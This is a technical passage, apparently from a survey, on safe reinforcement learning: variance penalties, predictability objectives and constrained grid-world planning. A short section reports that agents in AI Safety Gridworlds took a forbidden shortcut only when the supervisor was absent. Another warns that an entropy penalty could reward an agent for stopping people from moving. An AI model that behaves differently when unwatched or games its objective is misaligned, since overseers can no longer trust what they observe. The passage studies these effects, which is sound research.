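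These results are for the best of four weights in each game, and performance did not improve steadily as the weight increased. At ψ = 0.05, the Ms. Pacman agent had a larger spread than the unpenalised one, and the Amidar agent's mean fell to 569 before rising to 925 at ψ = 0.10. With five runs per setting, some of the improvement may come from selecting a weight whose runs happened to go well.

Jain and colleagues conclude from recordings of Ms. Pacman that the penalised agent understands where the variability in its rewards comes from. It ate the power pellets that make the ghosts flee, and it survived longer. The update rule gives only weak support for this explanation. An Atari game starts almost identically each time, so a penalty on the first action applies to the opening and could affect later play only through the weights the network shares between situations. The penalty may instead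 have helped by changing how the network learned.

### The variance of the whole return

A penalty that covers the whole episode needs the variance of the return from each state and action. The older way to get it is indirect. Tamar and Mannor (2013), in *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms*, estimate the average return and the average squared return, and use the identity

Var(G) = E[G²] − E[G]²

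where G is the discounted return. The difficulty is that this subtracts one large number from another. If the mean return is 40 and its variance is 64, the average squared return is 1664. An error of 1 percent in that number is about 17, or a quarter of the variance.

Craig Sherstan and colleagues proposed a direct estimate in 2018, and Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, built a learning algorithm on it. The idea is to split the surprise in an episode into the part that comes now and the part that comes later. Let G′ be the return from the next step on. The definition of the TD error gives

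G − Q(s, a) = δ + γ[G′ − Q(s′, a′)]

Squaring both sides and averaging produces δ², the squared later surprise, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because once the next state and action are known, the later surprise averages zero whatever δ was. The variance σ therefore follows a recursion of the same form as the one for ordinary values:

σ(s, a) = E[δ² + γ²σ(s′, a′)]

The squared TD error replaces the reward, and γ² replaces γ. Suppose the coin toss on the NOISY route comes at the third step and γ is 0.99. The variance is then 100 for that step, 98 for the second step and 96 for the first. The starting cell now carries a penalty for later noise, which it did not in Safe Option-Critic.

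The variance-penalised actor-critic maximises E[Q − ψσ], where Q is the expected return, σ is the variance of the return and ψ sets the size of the penalty. One critic learns Q from the temporal-difference error δ, and a second learns σ from the error δ² + γ²σ(s′, a′) − σ(s, a). The actor favours actions with high Q and low σ. The value critic has to learn fastest, then the variance critic, then the actor, so that the variance critic and the actor use estimates that have nearly settled. In a four-rooms grid world with frozen cells whose rewards had a standard deviation of 8, and with ψ = 0.015, the method had about the same mean return over 100 runs as an ordinary actor-critic. Its return varied less than that of the ordinary actor-critic or Tamar and Mannor's method.

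Jain and colleagues also derived an off-policy version, which learns about one policy from the behaviour of another, in this case an agent that moved at random. In a grid version of puddle world, it had the lowest variance of the methods they compared, without losing mean return. In the continuous version, a larger ψ lowered the variance substantially and the mean slightly.

The actor's update penalises each action for the variance of what follows it, but omits the variance that the policy creates by choosing at random between actions of different value. Suppose an agent makes one forced move and then has two actions. It picks the first, which gives a reward of 1, with probability p, and otherwise the second, which gives 0. The variance of its return is p(1 − p), and the agent could eliminate it by always picking the same action. But each action has a certain outcome, so σ is 0 for both and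 the penalty does not discourage choosing at random. Tamar and Mannor handle this case correctly because their formula uses the average squared return, which differs between the two actions. The omission matters little in four rooms, where most of the noise comes from the frozen cells.

### Simulated robots

Jain and colleagues then added a variance critic to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for continuous control, and trained it on three walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They compared the mean and variance of the score over 100 episodes per trained policy. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, shows how much the variance would fall if every score shrank by the same percentage as the mean.

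| Robot | Mean, PPO | Mean, penalised | Fall in mean | Fall in variance | Fall from shrinking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1557 | 1373 | 12% | 93% | 22% |
| Hopper | 1944 | 1624 | 16% | 39% | 30% |
| Walker2d | 3058 | 2625 | 14% | 24% | 26% |

On the continuous benchmarks, making outcomes more consistent reduced reward, because the tasks were not designed to make erratic behaviour worthless. The result for HalfCheetah is strong. For Walker2d, the variance fell no more than it would have if every score had been 14 percent lower, so the scores were as inconsistent as before relative to their mean. The result for Hopper is only slightly better than for Walker2d.

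The indirect method had a milder tradeoff on HalfCheetah, where it halved the variance and lowered the mean score by 2 percent. It hardly changed the variance on the other two robots. Because each method was tested with only one weight, the results can't show which would give the lower variance at the same mean score.

MuJoCo's physics are also deterministic, so the spread in scores comes largely from varied starting positions and the policy's random choices, which the actor's update covers only partly. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, avoid these robots because, they argue, several kinds of uncertainty mix there and obscure the effect of a variance penalty.

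### Doing without a variance critic

A second critic adds its own errors, which distort the actor's updates, and it needs a separate learning rate. In September 2026, Panda and colleagues replaced it with two estimators from statistics, both based on how much the ordinary value estimates fluctuate.

The random scaling estimator follows the history of each value estimate. If Q₁ to Qₙ are the successive estimates for one state and action and Q̄ is their average, it computes

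V = (1/n²) Σⱼ (Σᵢ≤ⱼ (Qᵢ − Q̄))²

The inner sum adds the deviations from the average up to update j, and the outer sum runs over all updates. V is high when noisy rewards keep changing the estimate. The agent can update V as it learns by storing three numbers for each state and action.

The bootstrap estimator keeps ten extra tables of values. After each move, it updates each table with probability one half, so the tables are based on different samples of the agent's experience. The penalty is the variance between the tables' values.

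Both methods cap the penalty so that it can't overwhelm the value estimates early in training. Panda and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning converges as long as the penalty is bounded, whether or not it is accurate. The proof doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy has consistent returns. Neither estimator directly measures the spread of returns. With enough data and shrinking updates, for example, the ten tables come to agree even if the return still varies widely between episodes. The case for using either estimator therefore depends on experiments that measure the return directly.

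Panda and colleagues first tested these on a puddle world of 12 by 12 cells, with a frozen block in the middle and a goal reward of 50. Q-learning with either estimator lowered the variance of the return by more than 30 percent at every weight β of 0.01 or above, and the mean return fell by less than 5 percent at every weight up to 0.1. At 0.1, random scaling cut the variance from about 3000 to about 500. At 0.3, the variance fell further, but the mean return began to fall noticeably. In the continuous version, the actor-critic methods reduced variance by 40 to 50 percent. As in the earlier puddle worlds, the frozen cells give the same average reward as the others, so the small loss of return is partly due to the environment.

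A manufacturing task in which safety and reward conflict shows more clearly how much reward the penalty gives up. Panda and colleagues built a simulator from 58,240 sensor measurements taken on a production line for superconducting wire, and added noise that grows when the controls approach their limits or change abruptly. The agent adjusts a heater to maintain a high critical current, the most current the wire can carry without resistance. With random scaling and β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the return fell by 63 percent, from 6.78 to 2.52, while the mean return fell by 4 percent and the average critical current by 6 percent. At the same weight, the bootstrap estimator increased the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55, and it needed a weight ten times larger to achieve a 44 percent reduction. The researchers' explanation is that disagreement between the tables mainly reflects a lack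 of data, whereas the variation in this task comes from noise that more data can't remove.

### Choosing the weight

The weight is the number of points of mean return the agent will give up to reduce the variance by one unit. NOISY has a mean of 14 and a variance of 100, and DETOUR has a mean of 10 and no variance, so the agent prefers DETOUR when the weight exceeds 4/100, or 0.04. If the designer doubles every reward, the means double but the variance quadruples, so the weight must be halved to keep the same preference.

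A weight that works for one method is little guide to the right weight for another, because the methods multiply it by different quantities. Safe Option-Critic uses the squared TD error of one action, the variance-penalised actor-critic uses the variance of the whole return, and the 2026 methods use the fluctuation of value estimates. The useful range can change even within one environment. When Panda and colleagues switched from Q-learning to an actor-critic in their grid, they selected a weight of 0.01 for random scaling and 0.005 for the bootstrap, at or below the bottom of the range that had worked before.

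They therefore tune each method separately. They train an agent at each of several weights from 0.001 to 0.3 and measure the mean and variance of the return for the finished policies. They discard every weight that lowers the mean by more than 5 percent compared with an unpenalised agent, then keep the remaining weight with the lowest variance. The 5 percent limit is a judgement about how much return to give up for consistency, and a designer can set it higher where erratic behaviour is dangerous.

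The limit on lost return is essential because a weight that is far too large can look excellent on variance alone. At ψ = 0.25 the Q*Bert agent had the smallest standard deviation of any setting, 134 points, because it scored about 300 in every game instead of 17,000. Jain and colleagues found that agents with very large weights became extremely cautious and explored less. Large weights also reduced exploration and return for the variance-penalised actor-critic in four rooms. A likely cause is that TD errors are large early in training because the value estimates are still wrong. The penalty applies to these errors as well as to real noise, so it discourages the agent from trying the actions it knows least about.

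Too large a penalty weight doesn't always lower the mean return. In the wire task, raising the weight β from 0.1 to 1 increased the standard deviation from 2.52 to 4.16. Panda and colleagues write that β = 1 made both objectives worse, but their own results show that the mean return rose from 57.0 to 58.0. A designer would notice the loss of consistency only by measuring the spread at several weights.

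The designer can also delay the penalty if it stops the agent from exploring. Panda and colleagues omit the penalty for the first five episodes when they use random scaling. In their paper on the variance-penalised actor-critic, Jain and colleagues suggest raising the penalty's weight gradually during training, so that the agent explores first and becomes consistent later, but they didn't test this.

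## Making the agent's path predictable

A penalty on reward variance leaves an agent free to wander at random between equally good cells. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead penalise the entropy rate of the states that an observer sees.

### The entropy rate

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes y have probabilities p(y), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a guaranteed outcome has 0, and a 90/10 gamble has 0.47.

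Under a fixed policy π, the agent moves from state x to state y with some probability P_π(x, y). The uncertainty about its next move from x is the local entropy:

l_π(x) = −Σ P_π(x, y) log P_π(x, y)

The entropy rate is the long-run average of the local entropy over the states the agent visits.

Suppose a robot patrols a kitchen and a hall. At each step, it moves from the kitchen to the hall with probability 0.1, or from the hall to the kitchen with probability 0.5. The local entropy is 0.47 bits in the kitchen and 1 bit in the hall. In the long run, the robot leaves each room equally often, so it spends five sixths of its time in the kitchen. The entropy rate is therefore 5/6 × 0.47 + 1/6 × 1, or about 0.56 bits per step. If the robot changed rooms at every step, the rate would be zero, because its current room would determine its next one.

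When states are continuous, entropy can be negative, because the entropy of a bell curve falls without limit as the curve narrows. In this case, only the difference between two agents' entropy rates is meaningful.

### Why standard training rewards random actions

Agents need some randomness to explore, and several common algorithms reward it. PPO usually adds a small bonus for the entropy of the agent's choice of action. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm for continuous control, makes this entropy part of the objective.

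Suppose a SAC agent reaches a fork between two corridors, one worth 0.2 points less than the other. If the weight on entropy is also 0.2, with natural logarithms, the best policy under SAC's objective takes the worse corridor 27 percent of the time. If the corridors are equally good, it takes each half the time. A designer can remove this randomness after training by having the agent always take its most likely action, but uncertainty from the environment remains, such as a slippery floor on the route the agent has learned.

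### The objective and its surrogate

Predictability-Aware RL, the method of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] − k h(π) over all policies

Here r_t is the reward at step t, h(π) is the entropy rate of policy π, and k is the number of points of discounted return that the agent should give up to lower the entropy rate by one unit.

The entropy rate is an average over steps, so an algorithm could in principle treat the local entropy as a cost and minimise its average. But the standard theory needs a cost that depends only on the state and the action, and the local entropy also depends on the policy. At the fork, an agent that always goes left has a local entropy of 0, and one that tosses a coin has a local entropy of 1 bit, even when both happen to go left. The researchers therefore replace it with a surrogate that measures only the uncertainty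 left once the agent has chosen action u:

s(x, u) = −Σ P(x, u, y) log P(x, u, y)

The average surrogate, h_s(π), is never higher than the true entropy rate, because mixing several actions at random can only add uncertainty on average. For a deterministic policy the two are equal. Since the surrogate is an ordinary cost, the standard theory guarantees that some deterministic policy π* minimises its average. For any other policy π,

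h(π) ≥ h_s(π) ≥ h_s(π*) = h(π*)

so π* also has the lowest true entropy rate. The result assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, and it covers entropy alone. For the combined objective, the researchers prove only that training converges to a local optimum.

In a deterministic environment, the surrogate is zero for every policy, including one that picks each move at random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the penalty steers the agent away from uncertain regions without directly discouraging exploration. But the penalty also won't stop a robot from choosing randomly at the fork, so a designer who wants a predictable robot should make its policy deterministic before people have to work near it.

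### Estimating entropy from prediction errors

The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it learns a model of them and uses it to compute the surrogate. The estimate is nearly right if the model is. In a grid of 15 states, if the model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability of each transition, the error in the surrogate is at most about 0.12 bits.

For continuous states, the researchers assume that the next state follows a bell curve around its average. The entropy then depends only on the variance, and the agent can estimate the variance from how far its predictions miss:

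s(x, u) ≈ log E[(f(x, u) − y)²]

where f(x, u) is a neural network's prediction of the next state and y is the state that followed. The network only has to learn the average outcome, which is much easier than learning the whole distribution. The researchers acknowledge that the bell curve is a strong assumption. It fits badly when, for example, a car ahead may turn left or right but never goes straight.

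Training alternates between updating the model and updating the policy. The agent collects experience, improves the model on it, and scores each transition by its estimated entropy. A second critic learns to predict the future entropy from each state, so the penalty also discourages steps that are harmless in themselves but lead towards an unpredictable area. PPO then updates the policy using both return and entropy.

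In practice, the researchers drop the logarithm and penalise the squared error, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity wherever the outcome is certain. They justify this by noting that the logarithm always rises with the variance. This holds for a single transition, but a higher average variance doesn't always mean a higher average log-variance. Suppose a robot's movements have a variance of 0.0001 in nine steps out of ten and 100 in the tenth, when it lunges. Its average log-variance is −7.8, so by that measure it is far more predictable than a steady robot with a variance of 1 and a log-variance of 0. But its average variance is about 10, ten times that of the steady robot. The version used in training therefore penalises rare lunges much more heavily than the entropy rate does.

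### Grid tasks and driving

The researchers built two grid tasks in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision or a fall into lava. In one, obstacles move about at random, and the agent can stop them with a switch, which lowers its reward for reaching the goal to 0.95. Ordinary PPO agents tried to dodge the obstacles, while the predictability-aware agents consistently used the switch and then crossed freely. In the other task, much of the floor is slippery, and an agent on it has a 35 percent chance of spinning to face a random direction. PPO agents crossed the slippery part, while the predictability-aware agents went around it and repeatedly followed the same path. Their rewards stayed close to PPO's in both tasks, which isn't surprising because using the switch lowered the reward by only 0.05 and avoiding the slippery floor took only a short detour.

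The switch also exposes a problem with the objective. The state includes the positions of the obstacles, so their movements count towards the agent's entropy rate. If the obstacles were people, the agent would have the same incentive to stop them from moving.

Driving is a harder test because the agent can't switch off the traffic. On a simulated highway, the agent earns reward for keeping to a desired speed and loses reward for collisions. PPO earned 18.9 at a speed of 5.62, with an entropy rate of −0.88. The predictability-aware agent with k = 0.5 earned 21.0 at a speed of 5.06, with an entropy rate of −1.51. By the formula above, the lower entropy rate corresponds to a typical squared prediction error about 47 percent smaller. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the agent learned to avoid risky overtaking, so it drove more slowly but its episodes lasted longer.

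PPO could have learned the same slower policy without the penalty, so it had probably not found the best policy for the task, and the penalty helped it find a better one. The 11 percent gain in reward therefore doesn't show that an agent can always be made predictable without losing reward.

At a simulated roundabout, the result was the opposite. The most predictable agent drove faster than the PPO agent, had shorter episodes and earned less reward. Episodes in this simulator normally end early when the car crashes, so the shorter episodes suggest more collisions, although the researchers do not report collision counts. One plausible reason is that driving straight through reduces the time spent among other cars, whose movements are hard to predict. If so, the penalty improved the agent's predictability score but made it less safe in the ordinary sense.

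### Simulated robots

The researchers varied k from 0.05 to 0.5 on three walking robots in the MuJoCo simulator. They trained ten agents at each setting and tested each agent over 50 episodes. The table shows the results of tests in which the agents didn't randomise their actions; k = 0 is ordinary PPO.

| k | Walker2d return | Walker2d entropy rate | Ant return | Ant entropy rate | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah entropy rate |
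|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3145 | 0.74 | 3014 | 0.52 | 5192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3414 | −0.16 | 3185 | 0.27 | 5116 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2279 | −0.20 | 2634 | −0.41 | 5342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1794 | −1.51 | 1612 | −4.77 | 5687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1212 | −1.98 | 1218 | −6.44 | 4463 | −0.97 |

At k = 0.05, every robot became more predictable with no clear loss of return. The small gains in return may be due to chance, since the standard deviation was about 1000 points or more at every setting. At k = 0.5, Walker2d and Ant lost about 60 percent of their reward, but HalfCheetah lost only 14 percent.

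Under a heavy penalty, the Ant agent became predictable largely by doing very little. Its episodes grew from 808 to 986 steps, close to the maximum of 1000, while its return fell by more than half, to 1218. The task pays 1 point for each step the robot stays upright, so standing still for 986 steps would earn most of that return. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that is too good at lowering its entropy rate may get stuck in a small set of states.

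The entropy rates in these tests mostly reflect how badly a neural network predicts the robot's movements. MuJoCo's physics are deterministic, so an agent that never randomises its actions has a certain next state. Yet one such agent, trained with the DDPG algorithm, had a measured entropy rate of 4.14 on Ant, while a SAC agent with a predictability penalty of k = 1 scored −0.70. Randomness can't explain why the DDPG agent scored higher. The method seems to teach the robots to move in ways that a network can learn, which may be more useful than a low entropy rate in the strict sense, because human observers don't know a robot's exact dynamics either.

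### Penalising information and penalising surprise

Other methods produce predictable behaviour as a consequence of penalising something else. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, penalise the information an agent takes from its observations. The agent's policy doesn't see the state s directly. An encoder φ compresses the state into a code z, and the policy chooses its action from z. A model m predicts the next code from the present code and action. The agent then trains on a modified reward:

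r + λ[log m(z′|z, a) − log φ(z′|s′)]

The bracket is minus the number of bits the agent had to take from the new observation beyond what it had already predicted, and λ is the penalty per bit. Suppose the encoder always produces the same code in state s′. If the model assigned that code a probability of 1/8, the agent needed 3 bits and the penalty is 3λ. The penalty falls to λ if the probability was 1/2, and to zero if it was 1. The designer sets a limit on bits per episode, and training adjusts λ to meet it.

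An agent can therefore save bits by ignoring details, by predicting better, or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a crowded road, where tailgating and overtaking may get a car to its destination sooner but require close attention to other vehicles. A policy penalized for using information doesn't overtake and leaves a larger gap. With the same number of bits, their method achieved up to five times the return of a standard method that compresses each observation separately.

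Unlike the entropy rate, this penalty ignores events that don't matter to the agent's decisions. A pedestrian pacing behind a fence raises the entropy rate if the pedestrian's position is part of the state, but the encoder can leave the pedestrian out without incurring a penalty. The agent then has no reason to make people stand still unless it needs to watch them. However, the model takes the agent's action as an input, so random choices of action don't in themselves raise the penalty. The surrogate of Jarne Ornia and colleagues has the same limitation.

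The researchers compared the two methods on MuJoCo robots. On HalfCheetah, the agents with an information penalty earned 5105 and 6003 points, while the agents with an entropy penalty earned about 11,000 and had much lower entropy rates. On Hopper, the best agent of each kind earned about 2650, but the entropy rate was 0.98 with the information penalty and −3.69 with the entropy penalty. An information penalty isn't designed to minimise the entropy rate, and the researchers call the comparison only qualitative. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary SAC agent, so it can't show how much reward either method gives up.

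*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) penalises unfamiliar states. During an episode, the agent fits a probability distribution p to the states it has visited, and its reward for reaching a new state s is log p(s). This works without any task reward in environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. Agents trained this way learned to clear rows in Tetris, where the board otherwise fills up, and to stop a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff. The agent can also look ahead. To escape from pursuers in a maze, it has to pass through unfamiliar doorways before reaching a safe room where little changes. Berseth and colleagues point out that the objective may have a trivial solution in a quiet environment, because an agent that does nothing sees nothing new.

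An agent can visit familiar states in an unpredictable order. The robot that changes rooms at every step has an entropy rate of zero, but it spends half its time in each room, so its average surprise is 1 bit per step. Another robot picks its room at random at every step, with a 90 percent chance of the kitchen. Its average surprise and entropy rate are both 0.47 bits per step. The second robot does better at surprise minimisation, although an observer can predict the first one perfectly.

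### What an observer expects

None of these methods includes a human observer. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) define predictability as the match between a robot's path and what a person expects when the person knows its goal:

M = (1/N) log p_H(path | goal, context)

N is the number of steps, and p_H is a model of the person's expectations. A higher M means the path matches those expectations better.

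An observer's average surprise can differ sharply from the entropy rate. Suppose hospital staff expect a delivery robot to take the left corridor with probability 0.9. A robot that always takes the right corridor has zero entropy but surprises them by 3.3 bits on each trip. A robot that chooses at random, taking the left corridor with probability 0.9, is less regular but surprises them by only 0.47 bits on average. The observer's average surprise equals the robot's entropy plus a term for the mismatch between the robot's behavior and the observer's expectations, and low entropy makes only the first term small.

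Staff who see the robot every day will soon expect it in the right corridor, and their surprise will fall towards zero. They could never learn to predict the random robot that well. The entropy rate is therefore a reasonable target for robots that work with the same people for months, but a poor one for robots that meet strangers.

To estimate p_H, Pagliarani and colleagues propose collecting the movements that people would choose or endorse for the robot, fitting a distribution to them, and lowering the probability of movements that make people intervene. They stress that such estimates are only proxies. Designers should check the estimates in new conditions against people's reports of surprise, how accurately people anticipate the robot, and how often they intervene. The proposal is a research agenda, and its measure has yet to be validated in experiments.

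The researchers also distinguish predictability from legibility, which is how early a movement reveals a goal that the observer doesn't know. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups can make its choice clear by swinging wide to one side. That makes the movement more legible but less predictable, because someone who already knew the goal would have expected a straight reach. They also warn that a good average isn't enough, because a single unexplained lunge may matter more than many normal trials. On this point, the squared error that Jarne Ornia and colleagues used in training is a better guide than the entropy rate.

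### When people exploit a predictable robot

People also change their behaviour once they can predict a robot. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to drive a simulated car while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person had 20 encounters with each of three controllers. The first merged transparently and signalled that it would yield. The second kept drivers uncertain about whether it would yield, so that they would hold back. The third switched between the two, becoming less predictable when too few of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

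On a seven-point scale, the median trust rating was 5 for the transparent controller, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the switching one. The median comfort ratings, in the same order, were 5, 2 and 4. Drivers also found the transparent car easier to anticipate than the switching one, with medians of 6 and 4. But they took advantage of it, advancing further along the lane as the encounters went on and leaving it less room to merge. The switching controller limited drivers' progress about as well as the unpredictable one.

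The transparent controller was both predictable and accommodating, so the ratings don't show which quality people liked or which one they exploited. Mun and colleagues tried to separate the two in simulation with a car that was predictable but assertive. Simulated drivers advanced about as far against this car (total progress of 1963) as against the accommodating one (1958), and less far against the unpredictable one (1534). The researchers conclude that the car loses influence because it is predictable, not because it is willing to yield. However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to turn aggressive whenever they stayed certain about the car's intentions for several steps, which made this result almost inevitable. A human driver who is certain the other car won't yield has a good reason to slow down, and the study did not test a predictable, assertive car on people.

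## Writing constraints into a grid world and computing the best trade-off

Penalties on variance and unpredictability work without a list of hazards. When a designer has such a list, a small grid world allows a more exact treatment, because a computer can find the best policy for any cost limit and calculate how much each limit reduces the return. That reduction depends on how the designer builds the grid.

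### Placing the hazards

The designer marks the hazard cells by hand or at random. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) uses a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell has a 30 percent chance of being a pit. The agent loses 1 point per step, gets 1000 for reaching the goal on the other side, and incurs a cost of 10 for each pit it crosses. A straight run of ten cells crosses three pits on average. The size of the cost matters only relative to the limit, since a cost of 10 with a limit of 50 allows the same policies as a cost of 1 with a limit of 5.

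Random placement may produce a grid in which no policy meets the cost limit. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw goals, restricted cells, costs and limits at random for 10-by-10 grids, and discard any grid whose limits no policy can meet.

The cost can depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything that makes a situation unsafe. In the side-effects grid of Leike and colleagues, the harm depends on where the box is, so the state must include the box's position as well as the agent's. If the agent and the box share 20 free cells, the environment has up to 380 states instead of 20.

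### Setting the slip probability

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) uses 8-by-8 grids in which each move has a 20 percent chance of sending the agent in a random direction. If all four directions are equally likely, the agent moves in its intended direction 85 percent of the time and in each of the others 5 percent. One step beside a hazard cell then carries a 5 percent risk, as much as a whole trip on the LEDGE route, and four such steps carry about 19 percent.

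Without slips, an agent can walk beside a hazard at no risk, so it only has to decide whether to go through it. Slips give the agent a reason to take a longer path farther from the hazard. They may also make a limit of zero impossible to meet, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid.

### Charging for each visit or ending the episode

If each visit to a hazard has a cost of 1 and the episode continues, d limits the expected number of visits. If entering a hazard ends the episode, d limits the probability of failure.

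Ending the episode also affects the reward. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a four-state environment in which every move loses 1 point. In its simplest version, the agent can reach the goal in two moves or enter an unsafe state in one. Both end the episode, so the agent loses 1 point by failing and 2 by succeeding, and the best policy is to fail every time. The agent heads for the goal only if the penalty for the unsafe state is more than 2 points.

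The grids of Leike and colleagues create the opposite incentive because reaching the goal earns 50 points. In their island navigation environment, the robot breaks if it enters the water, which ends the episode before it can earn those points. Ending an episode therefore acts as a penalty equal to the return the agent would otherwise have earned from that point, or as a bonus if that return is negative.

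### Setting a standard for each cell

A designer can also forbid every cell below a safety threshold instead of giving the agent a total safety budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) does this in 20-by-20 grids with random rewards and random safety values, and in a 40-by-30 map of real Martian terrain where any slope steeper than 25 degrees is unsafe. Once the forbidden cells are known, the problem is an ordinary MDP on the remaining cells.

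In these experiments, the agent doesn't know the safety values. It starts in a small safe area and infers the safety of nearby cells from those it has seen, assuming that neighbouring cells are similar. It treats a cell as safe only if it can also get back from there. No algorithm in the Mars test took an unsafe action. An agent that mapped the safe area thoroughly before seeking reward earned 49 percent as much as one that knew the terrain and the rewards in advance. A second agent, which stopped mapping once further mapping was not expected to increase its reward, earned 81 percent as much. Both agents obeyed the same safety standard as the fully informed one, so the shortfall comes from exploration and doesn't measure the reward lost to the slope limit itself.

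### Choosing the limit

A designer can find the useful range of d by solving the grid twice, once to minimise cost and once to maximise return. No policy can meet a limit below the minimum cost, and a limit above the cost of the unconstrained agent has no effect. In the four-route example, the useful range runs from 0 to 1.

### What the agent is allowed to see

The performance functions in *AI Safety Gridworlds* are hidden from the agent, unlike the costs in a CMDP. Leike and colleagues call an environment a specification problem if its performance function differs from its reward, and a robustness problem if the two are the same. In one specification problem, the agent loses 30 points of reward for stepping on a certain tile only when a supervisor is present, but the performance function subtracts the 30 points either way. Both deep-learning agents tested in the paper learned to take the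 shortcut across the tile when the supervisor was absent.

A designer could turn this into a CMDP by attaching a cost to the tile, whether or not a supervisor is present, and setting the cost limit to zero. The linear programme described below would then find the longer route around the tile, but only because the designer had listed the tile as unsafe. The hidden performance function tests how an agent behaves without that information.

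Island navigation comes closer to a CMDP. The agent can observe its distance from the water, and the researchers want this distance to stay above zero even during training. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process because neither algorithm can use the distance signal.

A performance function also combines success and safety in one number. An agent that wanders harmlessly for all 100 steps of an episode scores −100, far below the 35 points for an agent that pushes the box into a corner. Leike and colleagues accept this because they want the score to represent everything the designer cares about. A designer needs to record return and cost separately to find out how much reward an agent gives up for safety.

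### The linear programme

Without a cost limit, a computer can find the best action for each cell by working back from the goal. This no longer works under a limit, because whether the agent can take a risk in one cell depends on the risks it takes elsewhere. The standard solution is to search for visit frequencies instead of actions.

Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s, with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay. The return and the cost are then weighted sums of these frequencies, and the problem becomes

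maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to three conditions:

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Here r and c are the reward and cost of each action, μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The first condition is the cost limit. The second is a set of flow constraints, one for each state, which require the agent to leave the state as often as it starts or arrives there. If the agent tries to move right from a cell 0.8 times per episode and succeeds 85 percent of the time, it arrives in the next cell 0.68 times, or 0.67 after discounting with γ = 0.99. Without these constraints, the solution could place the agent in the most rewarding cell without a way to get there.

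An 8-by-8 grid with four actions has 256 unknowns, 64 flow constraints and one cost limit. A 20-by-20 grid with five actions has 2000 unknowns and 400 flow constraints. Standard software solves both problems easily.

The four-route example is small enough to solve by hand. The agent makes one choice at the start, so the unknowns are the shares of episodes in which it takes each route, and the only flow constraint is that they add up to 1:

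maximise 15.9 LEDGE + 14 NOISY + 17 HAZARD + 10 DETOUR

subject to 0.05 LEDGE + HAZARD ≤ d

At d = 0.5, the solution is to take HAZARD in 47 percent of episodes and LEDGE in the other 53 percent, for an average return of 16.4.

### Reading off the policy

The probability of each action in a state is its share of the visits to that state:

π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

If the agent never visits a state, the formula gives 0/0 and any action will do. A designer should still specify a sensible action there, in case the real environment differs from the model.

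Ma and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, which always picks the action with the highest frequency, and say it is equivalent if the optimal policy is unique. This is wrong when the best policy randomises, as the four-route example shows. At d = 0.6, the unique best policy takes HAZARD 58 percent of the time. The simpler rule always takes it, so its expected cost is 1, well over the limit.

Scaling can also cause errors. Ma and colleagues multiply all frequencies by 1 − γ, so that they add up to 1, and then divide the sums by 1 − γ to recover the return and the cost. Kushwaha and colleagues use the same scaled frequencies in their survey but leave out the division. With γ = 0.99, a programme that followed their formula would allow 100 times the intended cost.

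Published limits may be discounted totals or averages per step. Ma and colleagues report a cost limit of 0.1 and returns of about 0.5 for their 8-by-8 grids. Rewards in these grids average 0.25 per step, so even an agent moving at random would collect a discounted total of about 25. The reported figures therefore appear to be averages per step, and a limit of 0.1 would correspond to a discounted total of 10.

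### Planning with estimated probabilities

The linear programme requires the transition probabilities. If they are unknown, the agent can estimate them from experience, solve the programme, collect more experience with the resulting policy, and repeat. However, a policy that meets the limit in the estimated grid may exceed it in the real one.

Ma and colleagues guard against this by adding a safety margin to the cost of each action. The margin is κ/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, so it is larger for actions the agent has tried less often. After each round, the algorithm raises κ if the real cost exceeded the limit and lowers it otherwise. They tested the method on 100 random grids, with 30 rounds of 500 steps on each.

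| Safety margin | Final return | Final cost (limit 0.1) | Policies over the limit, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |
| Fixed, κ = 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| Fixed, κ = 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive κ | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |

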